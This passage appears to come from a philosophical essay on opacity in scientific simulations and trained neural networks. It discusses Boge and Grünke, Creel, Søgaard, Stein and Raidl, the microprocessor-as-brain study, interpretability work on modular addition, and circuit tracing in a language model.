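| Boge and Grünke | ATLAS | Justifying results and seeing how the program reaches them | Largely achieved |
| Lenhard and Winsberg | Climate models | Knowing how much each sub-model contributes to success and failure | Extremely difficult or impossible |
| O’Loughlin | Climate models | Tracing an error to its source | Difficult, but scientists often manage it |
| Doboszewski and Elder | Plasma around Sagittarius A* | Knowing which features account for success and failure | Not achieved |

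The verdicts on the ATLAS and climate simulations might well change if each were judged by the standard applied to the other. ATLAS physicists probably often couldn't say how much the parton shower, hadronisation and the detector model each contribute to a wrong prediction, because theory leaves so many choices open to them. Climate scientists who document their code, test it and use physics to find errors would do fairly well by the standard that Boge and Grünke apply to ATLAS.

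One successful diagnosis refutes the claim that diagnosis is impossible, but it doesn't show how often scientists succeed. To measure that, somebody would have to choose a set of known errors in several simulations before anyone knew which ones scientists would trace, then count how many they traced and how long it took. The two black holes come closest to a fair comparison, since the same collaboration used the same kind of simulation for both. It found models that fit M87* but none that fit every observation of Sagittarius A*, so how opaque a simulation seems can depend on what scientists use it to study.

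## Whether trained networks are opaque in a different way from simulations

The ATLAS physicists could reason about their simulation partly because people had written its modules from physical models. Nobody writes a trained network this way, because a training program sets its weights. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes networks opaque in a new way or only adds to difficulties simulations already have.

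### Opacity from complexity and opacity from the method

Boge and Grünke think simulations and networks are opaque for different reasons. A simulation like the one at ATLAS is opaque because so many models, parameters and pieces of code affect each other. Boge and Grünke call this opacity induced by complexity. Networks are complex too, but they also have an opacity induced by the method. Scientists tune a simulation themselves, intervening repeatedly, whereas a training program makes many adjustments to a network without anyone deciding on them, and the final weights don't show how the program reached them.

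In the earlier example of training, a weight moved from −1.5 towards −2 in smaller and smaller steps. A weight that started at −1 would have approached −2 in the same way, so someone who sees only the final value can't tell where the weight started. With thousands of weights and thousands of passes through the data, nobody can work backwards from the trained network to its training history.

Tests also reveal less about a network than about a simulation. A physicist who simulates a model knows what the program should do, so she can use a benchmark to check that she has implemented the model as intended. A training program extracts patterns from data largely without such a model. Tests can show that the resulting network classifies well, but not how it does so.

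Boge and Grünke regard both kinds of opacity as contingent, since Laplace's demon could overcome both. But their case for a difference in kind has a weak point, because automatic tuning isn't enough to make a result opaque. A program that fits a straight line to measurements also sets its numbers automatically, and the slope contains no trace of the calculation, yet anyone can say what the slope means. Engineers can also save every intermediate set of weights, but that would not tell them what the final weights do.

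### Sorting simulated Higgs events

Boge and Grünke use a 2014 study by Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson, who trained networks to sort simulated proton collisions, to illustrate what physicists give up. In some collisions, a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson decayed in steps into two W bosons and the known, lighter Higgs boson, which then decayed into two bottom quarks. In the others, two top quarks decayed into two W bosons and two bottom quarks. Both processes leave the same kinds of particles in the detector, so a classifier has to tell them apart by how the particles' energies and directions are related.

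Physicists normally help a classifier by calculating quantities that they expect to be informative. One of these is the invariant mass of a pair of particles, which equals the mass of the particle they came from. In units where the speed of light is 1, it is given by

m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²,

where E₁ and E₂ are the energies and p₁ and p₂ the momenta. Suppose that two very light particles have 62.5 GeV of energy each (a GeV is a billion electronvolts). If they fly apart in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and m is 125 GeV, about the mass of the known Higgs boson. If they fly in the same direction, their momenta add up to about 125 and m is close to zero. The two energies are the same in both cases, so neither of them alone reveals the difference.

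The formula also contains a hypothesis. If the heavy Higgs boson is present, the mass calculated from the two bottom quarks should cluster around the mass of the lighter Higgs boson, and the mass calculated from all the decay products should cluster around 425 GeV, the researchers' assumed mass for the heavy one. In background events, certain groups of particles should instead give the mass of the top quark.

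The researchers trained each classifier on 2.6 million simulated collisions, used 100,000 more for validation and tested it on another 500,000. They compared deep networks with shallow ones, which have a single hidden layer, and with boosted decision trees. Boosting combines many trees, each trained with more weight on the collisions that earlier trees got wrong.

Deep networks given only low-level inputs, which are close to what the detector measures, clearly beat the shallow networks and the boosted trees, even when these other methods were also given the physicists' calculated quantities. Adding the calculated quantities to the deep networks' inputs improved them slightly, while using only those quantities made them worse. The measurements evidently contained useful information that the physicists' formulas left out, and the deep networks could extract it.

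Boge and Grünke conclude that the greater success came with a loss of insight into how the physical variables are related. A physicist who selects collisions by invariant mass knows what she is looking for, while one who uses the deep network knows only that it separates the two groups better. The physicists still had their own formulas, so they lost nothing they had known before, but they lacked an account of what else the network had found. The later study by Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek addressed this kind of question by removing the information about one quantity at a time.

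The deep networks had five hidden layers of 300 units. A route through them passes through one unit in each layer, so if every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, there are

300⁵ = 2,430,000,000,000

routes. A person who followed one route per second would need about 77,000 years. Boge and Grünke use this number to argue that no simple algorithm is likely to let a human track the flow of information through the network. It makes the task look worse than it is, though, because the routes share their connections. There are only 4 × 300 × 300 = 360,000 weights between the hidden layers, and the network's output can be calculated without following any route separately. Networks have since become far larger. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, gives tens or hundreds of billions of parameters for large language models.

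### Numbers that nobody assigned a meaning

Those 360,000 weights are fewer than the million or so lines of code that can go into a full ATLAS simulation, yet the network is not easier to understand. A line of simulation code was usually written for a reason, and the variables have names. One number in HadCM3, for example, may stand for the temperature in a certain part of the ocean. In a network that sorts collisions, people have decided what the inputs and the output mean, but not what the hidden units mean.

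As early as 2004, Humphreys wrote that networks lack an explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs at the right level, and that their hidden units are inscrutable (quoted in Boge and Grünke). He and Alvarado later used the term "representational opacity" for cases in which people can't interpret a system's representations. A person may be able to read every number in such a system and still not know what any of them represents.

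Nobody decides beforehand what each weight in a trained network will stand for. This is a better candidate for a difference from simulations than the lack of a record of training. It explains why a fitted line is transparent, since the person who fits it chooses beforehand what the slope will stand for. It also explains why saving the intermediate weights doesn't help much, since their meaning is as unclear as that of the final weights.

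The difference isn't absolute, however. Some numbers in a simulation also lack a clear physical meaning, such as a parameter that modellers adjusted until the whole program fitted the observations. And a hidden unit may turn out to have a recognisable meaning, like the unit in the exclusive-or network that counts the ones. Boge and Grünke also warn against taking talk of representation too literally. Some philosophers hold that one thing represents another only if somebody uses it to do so. On this view, a network does not itself represent a physical quantity, but people can use it to represent one once they work out which function it computes.

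### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program as a whole carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

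Large simulations can fall short on all three. Scientists usually start with an algorithm they understand, but kludges may change the program so much that the algorithm no longer describes it accurately. Scientists may also know the algorithm but be mistaken about how the code carries it out. In Creel's example, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same calculation with two standard software packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. Faults can also occur in a single run, for example if a cosmic ray changes a stored bit.

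For a network, the question of opacity applies to both the training algorithm, which is well known, and the algorithm the trained network has learned. Someone with access to the weights and the input can trace how each unit of a small network responds, but this does not show how much each unit contributes to the answer or why the network succeeds. Creel concludes that the learned algorithm lacks functional transparency.

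| Kind of transparency | Large simulation | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Scientists usually know the intended algorithm, but kludges may have changed it | Engineers know the training algorithm, but often not the learned one |
| Structural | The code is hard to map because its parts interact | Each operation is easy to trace, but its contribution is hard to determine |
| Run | Requires records of the hardware and the input data | Requires the same records, and knowledge of the training data |

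The first row shows the clearest contrast. Scientists typically know the algorithm their simulation runs and have trouble working out its consequences, whereas engineers have trouble finding the algorithm in a trained network even though they know its operations. Experimenters have since recovered the algorithms of some small networks. But knowing the algorithm, or functional transparency, does not guarantee understanding an outcome. Someone who knows the rules of the Game of Life knows its algorithm but may still be baffled by the behaviour of a five-square pattern.

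Creel's example for the third row comes from Google researchers who in 2015 generated pictures that a network would classify as dumbbells. Many of the pictures included an arm. The researchers suspected that few of the training photographs showed a dumbbell without somebody holding it. They could not have learned this by reading the code, because the cause was in the photographs.

Boge and Grünke call networks algorithmically transparent in Lenhard's sense, while the computer scientist Zachary Lipton says they lack algorithmic transparency. These claims can both be true, because Lipton means that people don't understand the training procedure well enough to predict how it will behave.

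Creel also describes genetic programming, an automatic search that produces ordinary code. A computer tests many small programs on a task, mixes and mutates the code of the best ones, and repeats the process. The surviving program may be so long and unintuitive that people struggle to understand its algorithm. This supports Boge and Grünke's idea that leaving the search to a machine can cause opacity, but it also shows that networks aren't the only programs affected.

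### Which property of a network is responsible

Søgaard asks which properties of networks are enough to make a model opaque. He distinguishes inference-opacity, where experts can't say by inspection why a model gives a certain output for a certain input, from training-opacity, where they can't say how the training data led to the model's parameters. He then tests five properties that other authors have blamed for opacity, adding each one to a small model that everyone finds transparent and asking whether the model becomes opaque.

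| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values that vary continuously | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: effects that are not proportional to the input | No | No |
| Instrumentality: internal variables without a defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: training on one small batch of data after another | No | Yes, unless the result is guaranteed not to depend on the order |

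One of his transparent models is a small decision tree that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. This rule is nonlinear in the same way as exclusive-or, but it is easy to follow. Internal variables don't necessarily make a model opaque either. Physicists often replace the product of volume and density with the single variable "mass", and a tree that did the same would still be clear. But no one could follow a tree with a million nested conditions.

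Søgaard's other main example is naive Bayes, a classifier that combines simple frequencies, such as how often the word "good" occurs in positive reviews. Someone can count these frequencies by hand, and the order of the reviews makes no difference. Each parameter is therefore easy to explain, which makes even a very large naive Bayes model transparent in its training. A network with only two weights is not, since each weight may depend on thousands of examples and their order. Some methods that learn from one example at a time, such as the decision-tree algorithm ID5R, always reach the same result whatever the order, so he does not count them as training-opaque.

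Søgaard suggests as a bold hypothesis that no small models are inference-opaque. His hypothesis is about learned classifiers, and his measure of size would not work for programs in general. An ordinary layered network of the kind described earlier uses each weight once for every input, so the number of weights is a fair guide to the length of the calculation. A simulation may use the same few numbers millions of times. The Game of Life, for example, has very few rules, but a run may apply them thousands of times. If size means the number of steps, it is a source of opacity in both networks and simulations.

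The test also can't show whether two properties together make a model more opaque than either does alone. Nobody can take in the whole of a naive Bayes model with a million parameters, but a person can look up the word "good" and see how it counts, because its contribution is the same in every review. She can't do this with a hidden unit whose effect depends on thousands of others. Søgaard grants that such dependencies make networks more complex, but his test only determines whether a model is opaque, so it gives the same result for both models.

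He replies to the worry about combinations by pointing to small online random forests, which are groups of decision trees that learn from one example at a time. They have internal variables and are trained incrementally, but people can follow how they reach their answers. This shows that the two properties aren't enough to make a small model inference-opaque, but undefined variables could still make a difference in a large one, where the claim about representational opacity matters.

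### How the weights develop

Part of the training-opacity that Søgaard describes arises because engineers often don't record the order of the training examples. If they save the order, the data and the starting weights, they can in principle repeat the training exactly. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) examines what people still don't understand when they have all of this.

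Stein and Raidl use the term "learning opacity" for a lack of understanding of how a network's weights develop during training and of the phenomena that appear along the way. One such phenomenon is benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the errors in its training data but still predicts new data well. They argue that training behaves like a complex natural system in three ways, each of which makes training harder to understand.

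The first is sensitivity to the initial weights. A training program usually draws these at random from a distribution that the engineers choose. Stein and Raidl cite 2010 experiments by Glorot and Bengio in which the choice of distribution changed the error on new data by up to 12 percentage points. In a 2015 study by He and colleagues, a network learned its task with one distribution but failed to converge with another that differed in a single parameter.

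Part of the explanation is saturation, where a unit's output hardly changes when its input does. The hyperbolic tangent, a commonly used function, has a slope of 1 when its input is 0 but only about 0.01 when its input is 3. Since the adjustment to a weight is proportional to this slope, the weights into a unit with an input of 3 change about a hundred times more slowly, other things being equal. If many units start out saturated, training may take extremely long or never succeed.

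The second respect is feedback. The adjustment to each weight depends on the gradient, which depends on the current values of all the weights, and the adjustment then changes the gradient for the next step. Stein and Raidl's evidence here is the update rule itself. They suggest that this feedback may be one reason nobody has a manageable theory of how the individual weights in realistic networks develop. Researchers instead have to run experiments and generalise from the results.

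The third is dependence on the training data, including their order. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then moving to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Its accuracy on new shapes depended on when they switched. Hacohen and Weinshall found in 2019 that the order of the examples also affected how quickly networks learned. In a 2017 study by Koh and Liang, an imperceptible change to one training image reversed a classifier's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

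Stein and Raidl conclude that experts often can't anticipate even roughly how their choice of starting weights or training data will affect the network. The experts have to guess and then adjust their choices by trial and error, so they lack what Lenhard calls pragmatic understanding.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Sensitivity to initial conditions normally means that a tiny change has a large effect. Changing one parameter of the distribution may be a small change to the program, but it can make every starting weight larger or smaller, and the effects multiply from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers halves the signal, less than a billionth of it is left at the end, so it is not surprising that such a network learns badly. The altered image does involve a tiny change, but the researchers designed that change to have a large effect. They could calculate the effect, even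 though nobody could see it by looking at the picture.

### Whether learning opacity is irreducible

Stein and Raidl argue that removing these three properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, and that some sources of opacity in machine learning may therefore be irreducible. They are clearly right that networks need some of these properties, since a network whose weights did not depend on its training data could not learn from the data. But it doesn't follow that people can't understand a process with these properties.

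One of their own examples of sensitivity shows this. It is the rule discussed earlier in connection with the demon, which replaces x with 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, starting from 0.51 gives about 0.530, but starting from 0.52 gives about 0.996. Each step doubles a hidden angle, which explains the sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Training can be understandable in the same way. Take a network with a single input, one hidden unit and one output, and leave out the nonlinear function. Its two weights are u and v, so an input of 1 gives the output uv. If the correct output is 1, the squared error is (uv − 1)². With a step size of 0.1, each training step changes the weights to

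u + 0.2(1 − uv)v and v + 0.2(1 − uv)u.

Each weight's adjustment depends on both weights, which creates feedback. The outcome also depends sensitively on where the weights start. If they start at 0.1 and −0.09, both end up near 1. If they start at 0.09 and −0.1, both end up near −1. If they start at 0.1 and −0.1, they shrink towards zero, and the network never learns the task.

Adding and subtracting the two update rules explains this result, which might puzzle someone who only watched the numbers. Each step multiplies the sum u + v by 1 + 0.2(1 − uv) and the difference u − v by 1 − 0.2(1 − uv). As long as uv is close to zero, the sum grows by about a fifth per step and the difference shrinks by about a fifth. Both weights therefore go to 1 if the sum starts slightly above zero and to −1 if it starts slightly below, while a sum of exactly zero stays at zero.

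This shows that feedback and sensitivity don't rule out understanding, though it doesn't prove that people will ever understand the training of a network with billions of weights. Realistic networks are harder to understand at least partly because they have so many weights and because nobody has found quantities as helpful as the sum and the difference. Whether such quantities exist is an open question, and the fact that the three properties are essential to learning doesn't settle it.

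Researchers have looked for simpler descriptions of this sort. Boge and Grünke discuss a 2017 study in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on a task with 4,096 possible inputs and measured how many bits of information each layer carried about the input and about the correct answer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the training from 50 random starting points and found that the layers first gained information about the answer and then, over a much longer period, lost information about the input.

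Boge and Grünke were right not to present this as a result about all networks. Saxe and colleagues reported in 2018 that the second phase depends on the units' nonlinear function and does not appear with rectified linear units. They also found that networks could do well on new data without the second phase. The two phases are therefore not a general explanation of how networks learn. Even so, researchers found a regularity that held from many different starting weights, and others then worked out where it fails.

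Stein and Raidl think that choosing a coarser level of description might help, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of "irreducible". Some of the obstacles they mention are also ordinary research faults that better experiments could remedy. They cite Herrmann and colleagues (2024), who complain that experiments in machine learning concentrate too much on performance and often favour the result the researchers want, and that important concepts are poorly defined.

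### The case for continuity

Feedback and sensitivity don't distinguish networks from simulations, because simulations can have both. In a climate model, for example, clouds and the ocean affect each other, and a small change in the initial state can alter the later weather. Training even has the basic form of a simulation, since a program applies a rule to the current weights to calculate the next ones. The main difference is that a simulation's successive states are supposed to describe something outside the computer, whereas the successive weights are only a way of reaching a useful result.

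Boge and Grünke distinguish two sources of opacity, but they too see continuity with the rest of science. Scientists have always relied on instruments whose inner workings they did not fully understand, and Boge and Grünke treat the opacity induced by training as a special case of this. They add, however, that physicists can't ask a network that sorts collisions which intuitions guided it, the way they could ask a scientist who had made a discovery.

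Søgaard gives a reason not to make too much of this. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea all happen to have had bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnoea in another patient with bushy eyebrows, she may sincerely cite his symptoms even though his eyebrows influenced her. Psychologists have found that people's reports about their own reasons can be unreliable, whereas one can at least inspect every calculation in a network. But Mary's colleagues can question her reasons and compare them with the patient's symptoms, so they can test her explanation even if it is unreliable.

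Another argument for continuity is that transparency depends on what a model is for. In 1950, the economist Bill Phillips described a machine in which water flowing through tubes and valves stood for money flowing through an economy. However well observers understand the plumbing, they can learn about the economy by watching the water only if they know what each part stands for. Likewise, making a program's algorithm easier to follow may help little if nobody has said how its parts relate to the world.

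On this view, the same kind of network can be more or less opaque depending on how people use it. Engineers who want a network to recognise objects don't need its units to correspond to anything. Neuroscientists who use a similar network as a model of human vision need to know which of its parts correspond to processes in the brain, and may restrict its layers and operations to make such a correspondence more plausible. Simulations vary in the same way, since a program can give useful forecasts even if some of its components correspond to nothing in nature.

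The argument explains why people disagree about what they need to know, but their purpose does not determine how hard that information is to get. Suppose a physicist wants to know which quantities distinguish a new particle from the background. She can read the answer from her own rule if she selects collisions by invariant mass, but she has to do further experiments if she uses a deep network. For this purpose the network is more opaque, even if both methods are good enough for filtering data. In the study of Higgs events, she would also have to understand the simulation, because it produced all 2.6 million training examples.

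## Experiments that take apart systems whose every state is recorded

Researchers can experiment on a computer system more freely than on almost anything in nature. They can record every number in a network or every voltage in a simulated chip, change one part, and run the same input again. If complete access were enough to understand such systems, they should be easy to explain.

### Studying a processor as if it were a brain

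Neuroscientists can record only a small part of a brain's activity, and many hope that bigger recordings will reveal how brains process information. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this hope by applying common neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which was the processor of early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64.

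Another team had dissolved the casing, photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) were connected. A simulation built from this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used it to run the first ten seconds of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour and each transistor as a neuron.

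Engineers explain the chip at several levels. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers from its registers (small stores for numbers) to a unit that adds them. That unit contains adders for single binary digits, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would lead to a description like this.

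In one experiment they forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 all three games failed. Another 200 transistors stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Transistors do simple jobs that are not specific to any game, but breaking one can still stop only Donkey Kong. Suppose that a transistor carries a 1 from the seventh binary digit of a sum to the eighth. If only Donkey Kong happens to add numbers large enough to need this carry before its first frame appears, then breaking the transistor will stop only that game. It would be a mistake to call this a Donkey Kong transistor, and a researcher might make the same mistake by concluding that a neuron is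 specialised for a behaviour because no other behaviour needs it.

The other analyses also found patterns that did not explain the chip:

| Analysis | Finding | Why it did not explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to certain levels of brightness | The five examples examined have no direct role in setting the brightness |
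| Correlating transistors with each other | Pairs look almost independent, but larger groups do not | Very simple interactions produce the same statistics as a brain |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's activity helps to predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
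| Reducing all the activity to six components | Some components follow the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Knowing this says little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording judged that their results fell well short of a satisfying understanding. They could tell because they knew what a good answer looked like. Even the last analysis in the table, which picked up real signals, depended on this knowledge. They recognised the signals by comparing the analysis's six components with a list of 25 known signals, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

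### Objections to the processor study

One objection is that a chip is nothing like a brain, which is noisy, works on many things in parallel and evolved without a designer. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but think most of them should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has a single type of component, it behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can change anything in it.

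Another objection is that starting a video game makes a poor experiment because it involves so many operations at once. Jonas and Kording largely concede this, saying they would have learned more from breaking transistors if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They reply that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since hardly any behaviour depends on just one brain function. They also grant that newer methods might do better than the classic ones they used.

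The experiment with broken transistors was cruder than it had to be, because it recorded only whether a frame appeared. Recording which intermediate numbers changed would have shown much more about what each transistor does.

Jonas and Kording also concede that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them. Researchers would have had to supply the idea of an adder themselves, but they could then have tested it on the same recordings, which included everything the adders did. The study therefore shows that several standard procedures, applied without a good hypothesis, yielded little understanding from a complete record of the chip, but not that such a record is useless for understanding it.

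### Three tests of an explanation

The idea of a Donkey Kong transistor sounds reasonable but is wrong. One can judge an account of a system by whether it sounds plausible, whether it predicts the effects of changing the system, and whether it covers most of what the system does.

These tests can give different results. The claim that the subtracting network for exclusive-or works by counting is plausible and fits all four answers, but it wrongly predicts what happens when a hidden unit is missing. An account can also predict an intervention correctly and cover very little of how the system works. For example, someone who knows only that a car will not start without its battery does not know how cars work.

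### A network that adds on a circle

In 2017, Jonas and Kording mentioned artificial networks as another human-made system that people had trouble explaining. Since then, researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks do their tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more.

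Their network was a small transformer, the type that large language models use. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information from one position in the input to another, with layers of ordinary hidden units. This one had a single attention layer and 512 hidden units. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number as an angle and turns addition into rotation. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At one of the frequencies the network uses, adding 1 to a number rotates its angle by 14/113 of a full turn. The number 60 is therefore at 840/113 turns, which is seven full turns plus 156.1 degrees. The number 70 ends up at 242.1 degrees.

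The network does not store these angles, which we can call A and B, but their cosines and sines. For A these are −0.914 and 0.405, and for B they are −0.468 and −0.884. The attention layer and the hidden units then combine them approximately as follows:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B ≈ 0.79

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B ≈ 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, which is the angle for 17. To find the answer, the network gives each number from 0 to 112 a score. If C is the angle of a candidate answer, its score is

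cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

The last layer can calculate this as a weighted sum, because cos C and sin C are fixed numbers for each candidate. The score is 1 for the right answer, 17, and 0.998 for 9 and 25, whose angles are only 3.2 degrees away. A small error could therefore make the network choose 9 or 25.

The network avoids this problem by doing the same calculation at five frequencies, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113, and adding up the scores. All five waves peak together only at the right answer. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 25 only about 1.4.

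### Testing the account by changing the network

Nanda and colleagues noticed the algorithm because the network's weights and activity showed regular waves. The processor also showed rhythms that looked meaningful but were not, so this evidence alone would have been weak. The researchers therefore changed the network in ways that should have different effects if their account was right.

When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's loss rose sharply. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values calculated from simple formulas in sines and cosines. This raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. When they deleted the part of the hidden units' activity that carries the sines and cosines of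 the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the loss of about 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

This is much better evidence than the broken transistors provided. The account predicted which changes would ruin the network and which would be harmless, and it was specific enough to supply substitutes for most of the hidden units. It is not quite complete, because the five waves explain only 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. The remaining 5 per cent seems to be of little use for addition, but predicting the network's exact scores would require explaining it too.

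The network first memorised its training examples, then suddenly learned to add new pairs after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking". To explain this, Nanda and colleagues went back through the training and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. They found that the rotation method had been developing gradually since about pass 1,400, while the network still failed on new pairs. The jump came later, when the memorised answers faded.

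In this case, researchers overcame some of what Stein and Raidl call "learning opacity". But they could not track the frequencies until they knew which ones the finished network would use, and they still could not predict when the jump would come.

### The same answers from a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that many networks do not add by rotation. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was held constant. Both learned to give the right answer every time and placed the numbers on circles, but the standard transformer used the rotation method, which they call the Clock, while the other used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

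An ordinary clock face shows how the Pizza works. Modulo 12, the sums 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 7 + 9 all equal 4, and the midpoints of the three pairs all lie on the line from 2 to 8. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which rectified linear units can easily calculate. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which is easier with attention.

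The Pizza has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre. On a clock face, 3 and 9 have the same midpoint as 4 and 10, although 3 + 9 makes 0 and 4 + 10 makes 2. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

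Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. The score of the right answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are in the Pizza but not in the Clock, and the two networks differed in this way. The researchers then compared formulas for the two algorithms with the outputs of the constant-attention network, using one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

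The 75 per cent figure shows the risk of judging an account by how much of a network's output it explains. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula could have reported that a well-known algorithm explained three quarters of the output, with some noise left over, even though the network was using a different algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues could shift networks from one method to the other by varying the strength of attention. But many of their networks used neither. By their criterion, only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer networks that had learned the task placed the numbers on circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later. Knowing the task and the training code completely is evidently not enough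 to tell which algorithm a network has learned.

### Finding the right description

How networks multiply modulo a prime number looked harder to explain than how they add. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) called exact analysis of operations other than addition challenging. Networks learned to multiply, but when researchers broke the networks' weights down into waves, they found a mixture of all frequencies.

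*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this difficulty to the researchers' choice of waves. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents. This gives 3⁵, which is 5, the same as 12 modulo 7. If we arrange the numbers on a circle in the order of their exponents, multiplication becomes addition. A network that multiplies modulo 113 shows only a few frequencies when the numbers are in this order, and its algorithm is a form of the Clock.

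People could always inspect the weights of such a network, but they lacked a description in which the pattern was simple, as with the rule 4x(1 − x), whose steps double a hidden angle. More recordings in the old terms would not have helped them find that description.

### Tracing the steps of a language model

All these researchers knew the mathematics of the task and could look for it in the network. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a large language model does when it continues a text. Its hidden units are also hard to interpret individually, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One suggested reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

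Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method Anthropic developed to get around this problem. They train a second network to imitate the model's layers of hidden units. The second network has far more units, called features, but only a few are active at a time, so people can more often tell what each one responds to. The largest version for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active for each token (a word or part of a word).

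For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the model's next token. They draw these contributions as a graph, discard the weaker ones, and group similar features by hand. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in various contexts.

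For the sum 36 + 59, for example, the graph shows several parallel paths. On one, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that combination of digits, which favours answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, with features that respond to totals of about 92. Together, the paths single out 95. Hardly any feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

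Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the activity of groups of features in the model. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the features for the ones digit changed while the estimate of size stayed mostly the same, as expected from the graph, and the model output 98. This supports the claim that separate paths handle the ones digit and the size, but it doesn't establish in detail how the digits combine. If the model had produced the final 8 by adding 9 to 9, the same reasoning would predict 92 when the features for the final 9 were reversed, but the model output 91.

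Even in arithmetic, the researchers first gave a feature a plausible but wrong label. Judging from the texts in which it was active, they thought the feature for 6 + 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. They discovered the mistake because they could chart its response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can make such a chart for a feature that seems to respond to, say, harmful requests.

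### What circuit tracing leaves out

The graphs describe the imitation, which differs from the model. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the imitation chose the same next token as the original for half of the prompts, excluding those on which the original was wrong or very confident. For each graph, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the imitation match the model exactly, but nothing in the graph explains these corrections. In the graph for a disguised request to write malware, almost everything shown for the disguised words was a correction, so it was impossible to trace why the model refused.

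The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. When asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model correctly answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that they have found many cases where this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

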